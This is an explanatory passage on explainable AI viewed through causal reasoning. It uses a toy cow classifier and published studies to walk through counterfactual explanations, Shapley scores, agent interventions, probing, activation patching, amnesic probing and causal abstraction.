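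The bank can easily check its statement as a claim about the model by changing the income entry to $35,000 and leaving the rest alone. The statement is less reliable as advice to Mr Jones. He may have to change employers to earn the extra $3,000, and if the model also considers how long an applicant has held his job, the move could hurt his application more than the raise helps it. White and Garcez cite work on this problem by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, who proposed searching for the set of actions that takes the least effort, and treating each action as an intervention in a causal model of the person's circumstances. This would include the effects of the job change, but it requires a causal model of Mr Jones's life that is at least roughly right, and banks rarely have one.

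White and Garcez's main complaint is about understanding. Consider two banks that would both give Mr Jones the same explanation:

- The first grants a loan to anyone who earns at least $35,000.
- The second does the same, but also accepts $34,000 from anyone with an MBA.

He cannot learn from the explanation which kind of bank he is dealing with, or whether an extra $1,000 would have improved his score or made no difference until he reached $35,000. A counterfactual explanation leaves out how much each input matters, what form its effect takes and how it interacts with the others. White and Garcez remark that physicists would not accept a list of such cases in place of the equation that governs them.

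A single counterfactual lacks the generalization that Woodward requires in addition to particular facts. A customer who can answer only the one what-if question that the bank chose for him doesn't understand much about its model. The bank's statement arguably still meets Woodward's minimum, because it answers that one question. White and Garcez more or less allow this when they call such explanations shallow at best.

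The program CLEAR adds an equation to counterfactual explanations. It creates artificial cases similar to the one in question, runs them through the model and fits the equation to the results. It then compares the equation's predictions with the model's actual outputs for changed inputs. In one example, a neural network gave a person a probability of 0.26 of earning more than $50,000 a year. Changing the person's marital status to "married" in the input raised this to 0.57. The equation predicted 0.61, so CLEAR reported an error of 0.04. This result describes the network's output and does not show that getting married would raise the person's pay.

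### Which answers are worth having

An equation that closely fits a complicated model may be too complicated to help, and in the extreme case is as unhelpful as a complete list of a network's weights. Watson and Floridi conclude that an explanation must be simple as well as accurate, and they measure simplicity by how well the person who asked can use the explanation.

Watson and Floridi add that an explanation must be relevant. Suppose a bank lends only to people who are white or wealthy, in a place where the law forbids discrimination by race but not by wealth. Alice, who is poor and black, asks why the bank turned her down, and it cites her finances. Citing her race would have been just as accurate and simple, and would have mattered far more to her and to the regulator. Watson and Floridi call this "counterfactual eclipse".

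In their proposal, explanation is a game with repeated rounds, in which Bob explains the model's output to Alice. Alice says what she wants to compare the output with, what kinds of concepts she understands and what decision she faces. Bob queries the model many times and fits a simpler model that uses concepts she understands. She asks what-if questions about the simpler model until she can answer them herself. Three scores measure how much Bob's model differs from the original, how much Alice's understanding differs from Bob's model, and how much her decision improves because of what she learned. The scores can conflict, so the aim is to find a set of explanations, none of which can be improved on one score without doing worse on another.

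White and Garcez's requirement partly solves the problem of eclipse. If the bank had to state its whole rule, "white or wealthy", it could not mention wealth while hiding race. The problem returns when the rule is long and someone must shorten it. What to leave out then depends on what the listener needs.

Buijsman (2022) adopts Woodward's definition more directly, defining an explanation of an algorithm's output as a generalization that shows what happens in counterfactual cases. In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* ("XAI" is short for "explainable AI"), he counts a generalization as better if it has more abstract variables, a broader scope or greater accuracy. For the cow classifier, "it responds to grass" is more abstract than a formula about green pixels. These standards can conflict, since a rule covering every applicant to a bank may be less accurate about Mr Jones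 than an equation fitted to people like him. Unlike Watson and Floridi's scores, the standards don't depend on who is asking.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

Many programs score each input's contribution to the output instead of describing a change that would reverse it. A popular scoring method comes from Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a group's winnings among its members. His method adds the members one at a time, records how much each changes the total, and averages these changes over all possible orders. For a network, the members are the inputs, and the total to be divided is the difference between the output for a particular case and the average output.

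The method requires an output for cases where only some inputs are included, but a network can't run with the others missing, so they need substitute values. Intervention draws these values from the whole data set, regardless of the inputs already included, while conditioning draws them only from cases that match those inputs.

Intervention and conditioning give different results for the cow classifier, which responds only to grass. Starting from a photograph with both a cow and grass, we keep only the cow's shape and fill in whether there is grass. If we do this by intervention, there is grass half the time, so the average output is 0.5. If we do it by conditioning, we use only photographs with cows, 95% of which have grass, so the average output is 0.95.

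| Inputs kept from the photograph | Average output, filling in by intervention | Average output, filling in by conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shape only | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Grass only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With two inputs there are two orders, so each score is the average of two gains. Filling in by intervention gives

- shape = ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0
- grass = ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

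and filling in by conditioning gives

- shape = ½ × (0.95 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.225
- grass = ½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.95) = 0.275

Both pairs add up to 0.5, the difference between this photograph's output and the average. But conditioning attributes nearly half of that difference to the cow's shape, which has no effect on the output.

Janzing and colleagues use a similar example to argue for intervention. They regard the inputs as causes of the output, so they ask what happens to the output when someone sets an input to a value, which is P(Y | do(X = x)). Setting one input doesn't affect the others, so they should keep their usual distribution. Conditioning instead credits an input with the effects of inputs correlated with it. In the cow classifier, conditioning would give the shape half the credit if the two features agreed in every photograph and none if they were unrelated, although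 the network would be the same in both cases.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the popular program SHAP in 2017, defined their scores by conditioning. The conditional values were hard to compute, so the program approximated them by filling in missing inputs in a way that amounts to intervention. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by approximating the conditional values more closely. Janzing and colleagues think that intervention was the right method and that these changes made the scores worse.

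They also tested both methods on linear functions, where they took an input's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from its average. Intervention came closer to this value in simulated data and in smartphone recordings of people's movements. This is weaker support than it looks, because their measure already gives zero to any input with a coefficient of zero, and the two sides disagree about whether that is correct.

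The usual defence of conditioning is that intervention relies on unrealistic inputs. Only 5% of the cow photographs lack grass, but filling in by intervention pairs the cow's shape with bare ground half the time. In a real network with thousands of inputs, most combinations produced this way might resemble nothing in the training data, and the network's output for them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary cases. Some people also want to know what output to expect when they know only that a photograph shows a cow, and conditioning answers that question. The probability of the output "cow" is then 0.95, so the shape does carry information about the output.

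The second point is correct, but it concerns prediction, and a barometer also helps predict a storm without causing it. The first point is more serious. It is a reason to choose realistic interventions, such as carefully editing grass out of a photograph, but it doesn't justify attributing the grass's effect to the shape. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features requires causal context.

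Even when they come from interventions, Shapley scores do not directly show how the output would change if a feature changed. Grass gets 0.5 in the example, but removing it would lower the output by 1. The score measures a departure from the average, so for a linear model, an applicant with average income gets a score of 0 for income, however heavily the decision depends on it. The scores also conceal interactions between features. Suppose one classifier outputs 1 only if a photograph has both a cow and grass, and another adds 0.5 for each. For a photograph with both, compared with one that has neither, the cow and the grass each get a score of 0.5 under either classifier. But removing the grass lowers the first classifier's output by 1 and the second's by 0.5.

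### Changing an agent's surroundings

In this field, an agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment, each of which can affect what it observes next. Researchers can therefore change an agent's input by changing its environment. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues did this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021), with small simulated agents they had trained to earn rewards. In one experiment, an agent had to choose the left or right arm of a T-shaped maze, one of which contained a reward pill. The floor was either grass or sand, and the type of floor always indicated which arm held the pill.

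The researchers trained agent A only on mazes where floor and pill matched in this way, and agent B on every combination. Both agents found the pill almost every time in the matched mazes, so watching them there could not reveal which cue either one followed. The researchers then moved the pill at random without changing the floor, and separately changed the floor without moving the pill.

| Chance that the agent goes left | Agent A | Agent B |
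|---|---|---|
| The pill happens to be on the left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| The researchers set the pill's side to left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| The researchers lay the floor that usually goes with left | 0.996 | 0.515 |

Agent A followed the floor. When the researchers set the pill's side, A went left about half the time, as often as the floor pointed left. Agent B followed the pill and ignored the floor. These changes come close to satisfying Woodward's conditions, because a random draw decides them and the simulator can leave everything else unchanged. The researchers admit that discovering which other cue an agent is using can be much harder. Moving the pill showed that agent A was not following it, but someone had to suspect the floor before they could test it.

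In another maze, the agent saw a cue at the start and had to choose the matching side at the end. An agent with no internal memory succeeded at least 97% of the time. The researchers suspected that it moved to one wall after seeing the cue and then followed that wall, so that its position recorded which cue it had seen. When they pushed it to the opposite wall halfway along, it reached the correct side only 11% of the time with one cue and 0.4% with the other. An agent with an internal memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time. The push cuts the causal path from the cue through the agent's position to its choice, but leaves any path through an internal memory intact.

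The same method can test whether a skill extends beyond the cases an agent trained on. One agent learned to collect rewards that were always in the southern part of a room. It collected 98.6% of them there, but only 71% when the researchers moved them to the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. An average over the whole room would not have shown these differences.

Déletang and colleagues also studied a case with an unknown direction of causation. Two agents stepped left or right at the same moment, and one of them was usually copying the other. After observation alone, the chance that the blue agent was the leader was still 50%. The researchers then forced the red agent to step left. If blue stepped right, the chance that it was the leader rose to 82%, since an imitator would probably have followed red. If blue stepped left, the chance fell only to 36%, because a leader would also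 go left half the time. A single intervention gave weak evidence in this case, but the researchers could repeat it.

Sometimes an analyst has only a record of what an agent did and can't run it again. The researchers considered an agent that took a red reward when one of two gates was open, and asked what it would have taken if the other gate had been open. They assumed that every agent preferred either red or green, trained one of each kind for comparison, and estimated a 99% chance that this agent would still have taken the red reward. The answer depends on that assumption, and nobody can check it by experiment. An analyst who can't query the system loses most of the convenience that Watson and Floridi describe.

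These worlds were small enough for the researchers to list the plausible cues. The design also works for larger inputs if the experimenter can change one cue without affecting another, as Khanzadeh and colleagues did in 2026 with coloured digits.

### Is explainable AI causality in disguise?

Many methods for explaining outputs depend on a choice between observing and intervening, which suggests that the whole field may be about causation. Karimi (2026) argues for this view in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*. He thinks researchers disagree about explanations because they have no agreed standard of correctness, and that the true causal model of the system would provide one. He sorts their work into six questions. Two are about the data (what explains its distribution, and what factors generate it), two are about the model (how it turns inputs into outputs, and how its internal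 mechanisms work), and two are about a decision (why the model made it, and why it would have differed for another input).

Karimi's first theorem is that the true causal model is enough to answer all six questions. His second is that the true model is necessary, because any other model gives a wrong answer to at least one of them. But he defines a correct answer as the one the true model gives, and he assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions. The second theorem follows almost immediately, since any other model must give at least one answer that differs from the true model's and is therefore wrong by definition.

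He anticipates the charge of tautology, and replies that the true causal model is an ideal to aim at, like the best possible classifier in statistics, which people approximate but never reach. That is a fair defence of the ideal, but it doesn't show that someone with one question needs the whole model. For example, someone can find out whether a cow's shape affects the classifier's output without knowing why cows stand on grass.

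Karimi's argument also seems to move between two causal models, one of the world that produced the data and one of the network. He distinguishes them when he matches questions to targets, but his theorems refer to a single true model of how the data arose. Researchers who have a network's weights already have the model of the network, but they usually lack the model of the world. The network model is enough to answer questions about the output, but a question such as Mr Jones's, about how to get a loan, requires both.

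*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* argues against the proposal that explainable AI should give reasons for a decision, as a person does when she justifies what she did, and considers causal explanation more suitable. On one view of reasons, giving them would require the system to have recognizable concerns and beliefs, which black-box models lack. The paper also warns that describing the results of explainable AI as reasons could lead people to rely on them too much.

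Karimi accepts that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns or biases, and that how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on its purpose. He also notes an objection that structural equations may be a poor match for how people think. People ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, or if a reasonable person had acted differently, and both questions are hard to express with a fixed list of variables.

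## Explaining behaviour by changing internal states

In the cow classifier, the internal unit h1 copies the cow's shape, and the output ignores it. Someone who didn't know the weights could easily think otherwise. A probe, which is a separate classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations, would read the cow's shape from h1 without a single error. Like the shape itself, h1 predicts the verdict without affecting it, as a researcher would find by overwriting h1 with 1 in every photograph:

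- P(y = 1 | h1 = 1) = 0.95
- P(y = 1 | do(h1 = 1)) = 0.5

h1 and the output are correlated because the scene causes both. In a photo of a cow in a field, the cow sets h1 to 1 and the grass sets the output to 1.

We should expect many correlations like this one. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats a network as a causal graph in which the input is an ancestor of every other variable, so the input can be a common cause of any two of them. A doctor who suspects a common cause can measure it and adjust for it. A researcher studying a network already has the whole common cause, the photograph, but adjusting for all of it leaves her nothing to compare, because the same photograph always gives the same activations. She could adjust for the grass alone and find that, among photographs with grass, the output is 1 whatever h1 is, but she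 would first have to suspect the grass. By overwriting h1, she can test whether it affects the output without having to guess the common cause.

### Which arrows a network rules out

Reverse causation is easier to exclude. Within one forward pass, a later layer can't affect an earlier one, and the output can't affect any activation.

Most language models are transformers, networks that compute a separate list of activations for each token at every layer and pass information between tokens through a process called attention. In transformers that generate text, a token's activations can depend only on that token and the ones before it.

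An autoregressive language model writes one token per forward pass, and each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. Suppose a researcher finds an activation that correlates strongly with whether a model answers "yes" or "no". The activation may be a cause of the answer if she recorded it before the model answered, but it may be an effect if she recorded it afterwards. An activation in the middle of a long answer can be both an effect of the first half and a cause of the second. Her causal graph therefore needs a separate variable for each layer at each position in the text. She can test directly whether a word affects later activations by replacing it with another and letting the model continue.

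### Reading, removing and replacing

To probe a network for a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, a researcher runs many labelled sentences through it and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations and measures its accuracy on new sentences. She doesn't change anything in the network, and the result doesn't depend on the network's output. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, one might work out the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

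Some of a probe's accuracy can also come from the probe itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that probes can beat chance even on meaningless labels. Saphra and Wiegreffe report in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that many early methods appeared to extract more information from random activations than from a trained network's.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher runs the network normally, runs it again with the component held at 0 or at its average value, and measures the difference in performance. In the cow classifier, holding h1 at 0 changes nothing, but holding h2 at 0 makes every verdict "not a cow" and lowers accuracy from 95% to 50%. The effects are less clear-cut in real networks. Early researchers who disabled units at random found that performance usually declined gradually. One unit often carries information about several properties, and information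 about one property is often spread over many units. A drop in performance shows that a unit matters on the inputs tested, but it doesn't show what the unit was contributing.

Activation patching can be more specific, because the replacement value comes from another input. Millière and Buckner describe it in three runs:

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and store its activations. It answers "Paris".
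2. Run it on "The capital of Germany is". It answers "Berlin".
3. Run it on the Germany sentence again, but replace one component's activation with the value stored from the France sentence.

The researcher then measures how much more probable "Paris" has become, or how the gap between the scores for "Paris" and "Berlin" has changed. If either measure shifts strongly towards "Paris", that component carries information that affects the answer. She repeats the third run with other components to find which of them also affect it. In the cow classifier, she could start from a photograph with neither cow nor grass. Copying h1 from a photograph with a cow doesn't change the output, but copying h2 from a photograph with grass changes it to "cow".

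Ablation and patching fit Woodward's conditions well as changes to an activation, because the new value no longer depends on the input and the researcher changes anything else only through that value. They may not fit the conditions as changes to a *property*, such as a country's capital. France and Germany also differ in language, size and cuisine, and the stored activation might carry any of these differences.

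Saphra and Wiegreffe find four senses of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The narrowest covers only research that discovers causal mechanisms among a network's internal states, so probing alone doesn't qualify. The broadest covers the whole field of interpretability.

### Direct and indirect effects

Patching also makes it possible to divide an effect among routes. Pearl's example is a drug that gives patients a headache, for which they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable on a path from cause to effect. To write the general case, let Z(x) be the mediator's value when the cause is x, and let Y(x, z) be the outcome when the cause is x and the mediator is held at z. If the cause changes from x to x′, then:

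- total effect = Y(x′, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))
- direct effect = Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x))
- indirect effect = Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))

Measuring the direct effect requires a patient who takes the drug but uses only as much aspirin as he would have without the drug. Measuring the indirect effect requires a patient who does not take the drug but uses as much aspirin as he would have with it. No one can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so medical researchers must estimate both effects from groups. Vig and colleagues point out that researchers can run the same sentence through a network both with and without a change. Patching an activation from the changed input into a run on the original input gives the indirect effect. Changing the input but restoring the original activation gives the direct effect.

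They used this method to study gender bias, mainly in versions of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Given "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a 3.1% probability of being the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. They measured each effect as the change in this ratio divided by its starting value, so the total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the indirect effect through one component, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and gave that component the value it has for "man". As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, averaging this effect over many sentences shows which attention heads, the units that pass information between tokens, are most responsible for the bias.

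Vig and colleagues found that much of the effect passed through relatively few components. They were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, because they needn't do so when causes interact. Suppose Z copies X, and Y = X × Z. Changing X from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 1 on Y. But the direct effect, from changing X while Z is held at 0, is 0, and so is the indirect effect, from changing Z while X is held at 0.

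Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes the occupation as well as changing the gender, which limits what the result means. A head with a large indirect effect carries something about "man" that favours "he". It seems reasonable to guess that the association of nurses with women passes through the same head, but the result doesn't show this.

### Do attention weights explain outputs?

An attention head gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the tokens' activations. Since the weights are easy to display, many researchers coloured the words of a text by weight and offered the result as an explanation of the output. They assumed that heavily weighted words were the ones that mattered.

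Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, summarize three 2019 papers that debated this, mostly using text classifiers. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace scrambled the attention weights and found that performance sometimes stayed the same. They also looked for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave the same output, and found them. Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith set weights to zero, in some cases more than 90% of them, without affecting performance. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that some of these tasks were too easy to need attention, since making all the weights equal did no harm. They also objected to changing the attention weights while holding the rest of the network fixed, since the two had been trained together. When they allowed only weights that a trained network could produce, the weights could change much less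 without changing the output.

Grimsley and colleagues judge the dispute by Woodward's account. On their reading, an intervention must be "surgical", changing one variable while all the others stay constant. They argue that the relevant variables lie partly outside attention, because attention was the last stage of these networks and took its input from a long series of earlier calculations. They conclude that surgical intervention on attention weights is impossible and that the weights alone can't causally explain an output. They recommend that researchers look for non-causal explanations instead, such as mathematical ones.

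This is a stricter requirement than Woodward's. We can intervene on the weights even though they depend on earlier layers, because a hard intervention is supposed to cut a variable off from its previous causes. Overwriting the weights doesn't change the earlier layers. Grimsley and colleagues give a graph in which one variable affects another only through several more, and point out that the effect disappears if all of those are held fixed. This shows only that the first variable is not a direct cause. Woodward's conditions allow the variables on the path to change.

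So the experiments of 2019 do seem to have been interventions, and we can take their results at face value. For one attention layer at the end of a network, the output depends on

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where each a is a weight and each v is what the earlier layers computed for that word. Suppose a review consists of the words "terrible film", and the earlier layers have already mixed the words' meanings, so that v is −1 for both. The sum is then −1 however the head divides its attention. If v were −1 for "terrible" and 0 for "film", moving the weight from one to the other would change the sum from −1 to 0. An attention weight can therefore be a cause of the output in one text and make no difference in another, just as the gas level on the grill makes no difference while the igniter is off.

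Jain and Wallace's search proves less than their scrambling, because other weights may give the same output even if every weight matters, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both give 12. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection is about a different intervention, on the training, which would show what weights another network could have learned. But the critics of the coloured texts were right that displaying a weight doesn't show its effect. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that researchers still use attention patterns this way, but now more often check them by intervening.

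### What a probe can read and what the network uses

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model from Google that predicts words from their context. For each of six grammatical and related properties, they compared how well a probe could read the property from BERT's last layer of activations with how well BERT still predicted words after they removed the property.

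A linear probe for a property with two values, such as singular and plural, multiplies the activations h by a list of weights w and adds up the products. One can remove what it detects by subtracting the part of h that lies along w:

h̃ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

The probe now predicts the same label for every word. Another probe might still find the property along a different direction, so Elazar and colleagues trained a new probe, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a new probe was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. Because removing any direction might make BERT's predictions less accurate, they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before they removed anything.

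| Property | Probe's accuracy | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Kind of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

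The probes identified the starts and ends of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, but removing the information about either one didn't make BERT's predictions worse. Like h1, these activations carried information that the rest of the network didn't use. Across the six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property worsened predictions, though six cases are too few to be conclusive.

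In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict. With the word hidden, as in most of BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. It fell to 56.9% when information about where phrases start was removed, and to 56.2% when information about where they end was removed. Removing random directions lowered it slightly less, so the phrase information may have a small use in this harder task. The result for grammatical relations is also weaker evidence than it seems, because removing them took out 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. With the word hidden, the two did exactly the same damage.

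The harder problem is removing one property and nothing else. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for the cow's shape on a few photographs from the cow classifier, each of which has either both the shape and the grass or neither. These photographs don't distinguish h1 from h2, so the probe might give both the same weight. Removing the probe's direction then changes the activations for a cow on grass from (1, 1) to (0, 0), and the classifier's output changes from "cow" to "not a cow". The researcher has erased the grass as well as the shape, which Woodward's condition M4 forbids, so she would be wrong to conclude from this change that the network uses the cow's shape.

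Elazar and colleagues tried to detect such mistakes by giving the network the correct labels for the removed property and retraining its last step. Accuracy mostly returned, except for grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. They concluded that the missing property could account for the damage, but acknowledged that the removal might also have taken out unrelated properties. The test could miss this in the cow classifier. If the researcher restores the cow's shape and retrains, the network can match its old classifications at least 95% of the time, because the shape predicts the grass.

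*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the method's two assumptions, that a probe can read the property and that some procedure can erase it cleanly. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, address the second. They report that repeatedly removing directions also makes random changes to the activations, and that two newer procedures, mean projection and LEACE, remove the target more precisely. Greater precision reduces unintended damage, but it can't by itself separate two properties that always occur together in the data.

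### Where a model's stated confidence comes from

When asked how sure it is of an answer, a language model can reply with a phrase such as "almost certain". In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the model computes this confidence only when asked for it, or already while producing the answer. They mainly used trivia questions and Google DeepMind's Gemma 3 27B.

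The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then the instructions for rating confidence. It ended with a colon, after which the model gave its rating. Activations at a token can't depend on later text, so those at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating. If changing them changes the rating, the model has already computed something relevant to its confidence by the line break.

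In the patching experiment, the researchers took 200 questions on which the model had been confident. They replaced the tokens of each answer with averages from other trials, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest category. Then they restored the original activation at a single position in a single layer and measured how much of the confidence came back:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (original − corrupted) × 100%

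For example, if the original confidence were 0.85 and corruption lowered it to 0.05, a patch that raised it to 0.25 would have a recovery of 25%. At layer 25 of the model's 62, restoring the line break gave a recovery of 24.3%. Restoring the next token, which served as the control, gave −1.4%, meaning confidence ended slightly lower than without the patch. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of the confidence, but only in later layers. This result is less informative because the activations there feed directly into the rating.

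A probe would not have revealed this difference. Kumaran and colleagues could also read the model's confidence and the correctness of its answer from the control position, even though changing the internal state there had no effect. The h1 problem also occurs in this model, which has 27 billion weights.

A recovery at the line break might mean only that its activation contains the answer, from which later layers compute the confidence. To test this, the researchers copied the line-break activation from one question to another. The model's confidence fell when they copied it from a question the model was unsure about to one it was sure about, and rose when they did the reverse. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, although they also brought in the answer to a different question. This is an interchange intervention, a kind of patching that can test more detailed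 hypotheses about a network.

They also intervened on attention, which Grimsley and colleagues had thought impossible to do surgically. When they set the colon's attention to the question and answer to zero, the rating changed in about 10% of trials, no more than when they blocked a control token. When they stopped every later token from attending to the last token of the answer, the rating changed in 50% of trials. When they allowed only the line break to attend to it, the rating changed in 20%. The information therefore seems to travel from the answer to the line break and then to the rating.

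Kumaran and colleagues regard this as the dominant route, though not the only one. The patching result alone would not support that, since patching restored only a quarter of the lost confidence, although full recovery was unlikely because the rest of the text still carried the corrupted answer. The attention results are better evidence, but when the researchers blocked the whole answer instead of its last token, leaving the line break's link open only reduced the changes from 70% to 40%. The patching and swapping results also held for two other models, with some differences in strength. In one of them, which reasons at length before it answers, ablating the line break had no effect, perhaps because the reasoning carried the same information.

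### When a state represents something

Researchers often go further and say that an activation *represents* a property. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for this in 2023. The activation must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform some task, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects the first condition to a long philosophical tradition that starts from cases such as smoke carrying information about fire. Probing fits this tradition because a probe tests whether one can infer the property from the activation. But in Fred Dretske's version, something can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing were the same as carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Harding's conditions therefore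 need a weaker notion, on which an activation can carry information about a property by being correlated with it.

Millière and Buckner argue that probing supports only the first condition, and that testing the second requires an intervention. The unit h1 supports their argument, since further probing would never reveal that the output does not depend on it. They add that the intervention should change the behaviour in the way the hypothesis predicts, since almost any disturbance might make a network perform worse.

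Millière and Buckner use the example of a 2021 study by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues of how BERT makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "the keys that the man holds are old", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun "man". The researchers changed BERT's information about whether a word lies inside the relative clause ("that the man holds") to the wrong value, rather than erasing it. If BERT uses this information as English grammar requires, marking the verb as inside the clause should cause more agreement errors, and marking it as outside should cause fewer. Millière and Buckner take the experiment to confirm that the information has a causal role. The experiment also bears on misrepresentation, because the errors are what we would expect if BERT treated a word outside the clause as though it were inside.

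Other papers question parts of Harding's list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects to tying representation to a particular task, because a claim that a state represents something then explains less about the system's behaviour on other tasks. It also rejects the third condition. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but the paper argues that neither explains anything on its own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes similar conditions for beliefs, keeps the information and use conditions but treats the misrepresentation condition as redundant for its purposes.

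Dropping the third condition makes little difference to h1, which already fails the second. The unit h2, which we have described as responding to grass, is more puzzling because it also carries information about cows. It carries perfect information about grass and matches the presence of a cow in 95% of photographs, and the network uses this information to label cows. It can also misrepresent whether a cow is present, as when a photograph shows an empty field. By Harding's conditions, then, h2 seems to be a good candidate for representing cows. Overwriting h2 can't show whether it represents grass or cows, because the output changes in the same way in either case. Editing the photograph gives some reason to prefer grass, since adding grass to an empty beach changes h2 and adding a cow doesn't.

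## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Patching can show that an internal state affects the output, but several accounts of what the state holds may still fit the results. Researchers can test an account more strictly by writing it as an algorithm, with a variable for each intermediate quantity and an equation for how the network computes that quantity. They can then use the algorithm to predict the exact output that each patch should produce.

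Suppose that a network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. It might add a and b and then add c, or it might add b and c and then add a. Both orders always give the same total, so nobody could tell them apart from the network's ordinary outputs. A researcher proposes that one internal state, S, holds a + b:

- S = a + b
- output = S + c

### Swapping a state between two inputs

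To test this, she runs the network on (4, 5, 9) and stores the value of S. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3), where it would normally output 6, but overwrites S with the stored value. This is an interchange intervention. The input that supplies the value is the source, and the input whose run she alters is the base. If S holds a + b, the stored value represents 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds 3 from the base, and the output is 12. If S instead holds b + c, the stored value represents 5 + 9 = 14, the network adds 1 from the base, and the output is 15.

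With (4, 5, 6) as the source, she would have learned much less.

| What the state holds | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 15 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 18 | 15 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The source (4, 5, 6) can't distinguish the a + b hypothesis from the b + c hypothesis, because a and c are both 3 higher than in the base. If c were 2 more than a in all of her data, as it is in (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), no swap would distinguish them. Intervening doesn't help if the inputs she swaps between have the same correlation that misled her before.

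One swap can also match by luck, so researchers make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap equals the algorithm's output after the same swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a 2026 study of the language model Llama, is one of many papers that use it. Suppose the state holds b + c and the researcher draws every number at random from 0 to 9. The wrong hypothesis that it holds a + b will still score 6.7%, because a and c change by the same amount in that share of pairs. If the network answered only "yes" or "no", a wrong hypothesis might score 50%. A score is therefore hard to judge without knowing what a wrong hypothesis would score on the same pairs.

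### Intervening and translating in either order

Behind this test is a more general relation between two causal models, called causal abstraction. Atticus Geiger and other researchers set it out for neural networks in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, building on earlier definitions by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues and by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, restate the condition. Let L be the detailed model, such as a network, and H the simpler one, such as an algorithm. A map τ translates states of L into states of H, and a map ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. For every intervention i that ω covers,

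τ(result of running L under i) = result of running H under ω(i)

If the network carries out the algorithm, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Suppose the adding network has a unit u that equals 2(a + b), and its output is u/2 + c. The map divides u by 2 to get S and leaves the output unchanged. On the input (1, 2, 3), setting u to 18 makes the network output 12. Translating first turns "u = 18" into "S = 9", and the algorithm then gives 9 + 3, which is also 12.

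Usually the algorithm has far fewer variables than the network. In a *constructive* abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a separate group of units, with no overlap between groups, and some units may belong to no group. Geiger and his co-authors describe a small network that determines whether two numbers, x₁ and x₂, are equal. One unit computes x₁ − x₂, another computes x₂ − x₁, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The two outputs are equal only if the numbers are equal, so together the units correspond to a single yes-or-no variable, "same".

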